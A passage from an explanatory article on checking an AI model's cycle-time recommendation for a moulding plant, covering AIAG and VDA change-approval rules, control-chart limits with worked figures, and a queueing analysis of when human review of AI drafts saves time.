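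Prestolite also reports that the AIAG standard defines a significant production run as at least 300 consecutive parts. The supervisor's short trial is the same size and would miss a doubled defect rate about one time in seven. But part approval also requires measured dimensions, material tests and process capability studies, so it doesn't rely on counting failures. Measuring 300 parts at each setting would be enough to detect the shift in average warping described above. Prestolite wants measurements from each position in a mould that makes several parts at once, since one position may cool more slowly than the others.

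VDA's *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026), a January consultation draft, sets out the German industry's procedure. People from several departments assess any planned change. If it could affect the customer, the supplier involves the customer in good time and waits for a decision on whether a new approval is necessary. The supplier must also consider whether to repeat its performance test, which must show that the process can make the agreed number of parts to specification in the required time. The test conditions take account of planned scrap and rework, so a faster cycle that makes more parts but scraps too many would fail. In June, VDA QMC (2026), the association's quality centre, listed the revised edition as approved and expected to publish it in August. A supplier should follow the published text, which may differ from the draft.

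### Control charts after the change

Once the plant has adopted the new cycle, a control chart can find a problem that the trial was too short to detect. For the share of defective parts, the usual limits are:

Average rate ± 3 × √(average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ number of parts)

At 27 seconds per part, an eight-hour shift makes about 1,067 parts. If the plant sets the limits from the old defect rate of 1 percent, the upper limit is 1.9 percent, so 21 defective parts in one shift is a signal. If the true rate has risen to 2 percent, slightly more than half of shifts will give a signal, and the plant will probably notice within two or three shifts. If the rate has risen only to 1.35 percent, about 6 percent of shifts will give a signal, and the first signal will take 17 shifts on average.

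A chart of measured warping would usually react sooner. Neither chart includes the defective parts that inspection misses, so the plant also needs to track complaints by the part's production date. The FDA's guidance recommends continuing the more intensive sampling until there is enough data to estimate the variation, and using procedures that guard against both overreacting to single events and missing a real change.

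Until recently, car-part suppliers had to use separate American and German manuals for control charts. On 1 July, AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced the first joint AIAG and VDA manual on statistical process control. A plant that asks a model to set up a chart should name the manual it follows, because the model's training data probably contains much more about the older manuals.

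### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A model may take ten seconds to recommend a new cycle time that takes a week to check. Most of that week is the trial, which would be needed whether the idea came from a chatbot, a consultant or the supervisor. Whether the model saves time therefore depends on whether people can review its recommendation and correct its mistakes faster than they could prepare one themselves.

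Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analysed this comparison mathematically in May. In their model, tasks arrive at random and wait for a team of people. The team can do each task by hand, or let an AI system draft it and then review the draft. Some errors get past the review and come back later as extra work. The AI route saves staff time only if:

Review time + chance of a missed error × time to correct it < time to do the task by hand

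Suppose an engineer needs two hours to work out a cycle-time recommendation, or 30 minutes to review one from a model. If the review misses an error 10 percent of the time, and each missed error takes eight hours to fix, using the model takes 1.3 hours on average. If it misses an error 20 percent of the time, the average rises to 2.1 hours, slightly longer than working without the model.

Even when AI saves time on average, people may wait longer for an answer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, each task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and 15 percent come back for a long correction, so the average is 0.85 hours. These are the average waits before the team starts on a task, calculated from their formula:

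| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait when people do the work by hand | Wait with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

With a moderate workload, an occasional long correction delays everyone behind it, and these delays outweigh the time saved on other tasks. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a nearly overloaded team benefits greatly from any reduction in its average work. This result depends on the numbers chosen for the example. The paper has no data from real workplaces and treats all tasks as alike and all reviewers as one team. A plant could test the idea by recording how long staff spend on each AI-assisted task, including corrections made weeks later.

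Bartolucci and Vivo also derive a rule for deciding which drafts to check. A reviewer should check a draft when its chance of containing an error is above:

Threshold = cost of reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

If a missed error would do ten times as much harm, the reviewer should start checking at a tenth of the probability of error. A wrong summary of the night shift does little harm if the day shift can read the original log, so a quick look is usually enough. The reviewer should recalculate an OEE figure that goes into a monthly report. A new cycle time needs all five checks, because an operator can change the setting back in seconds but can't retrieve defective parts from customers. Holding the output makes the decision easier to reverse, so the plant can try more ideas. Where a defective part that reaches a customer could injure someone, or the advice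 is to buy a new mould, an engineer should also work through the decision independently before seeing the model's answer.

The money at stake can limit how large a trial is worth running. Under the earlier cost formula, running at 27 seconds for 2,000 hours a year would save about $20,000 if the defect rate stayed at 1 percent and lose about $37,500 if it rose to 2 percent. The 44-hour trial is clearly worth running, because its 22 hours at the faster cycle would lose about $410 at the higher rate, plus the cost of extra inspection. A trial of 15,000 parts at each setting is much harder to justify, because the two cycles cost almost the same near the break-even rate. At 1.5 percent, the wrong choice would cost about $8,700 a year, so the plant might do better to measure warping instead or leave the cycle at 30 seconds.

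In the model, the threshold for checking rises when the team is busy, because time spent on one draft delays everything else. Reviewers then let more drafts through unchecked, and Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring riskier work too. A supervisor is most likely to ask for a faster cycle when orders are late, which is also when nobody has time for a trial. The plant can decide in a quiet week which changes always need a trial and who may approve an exception.
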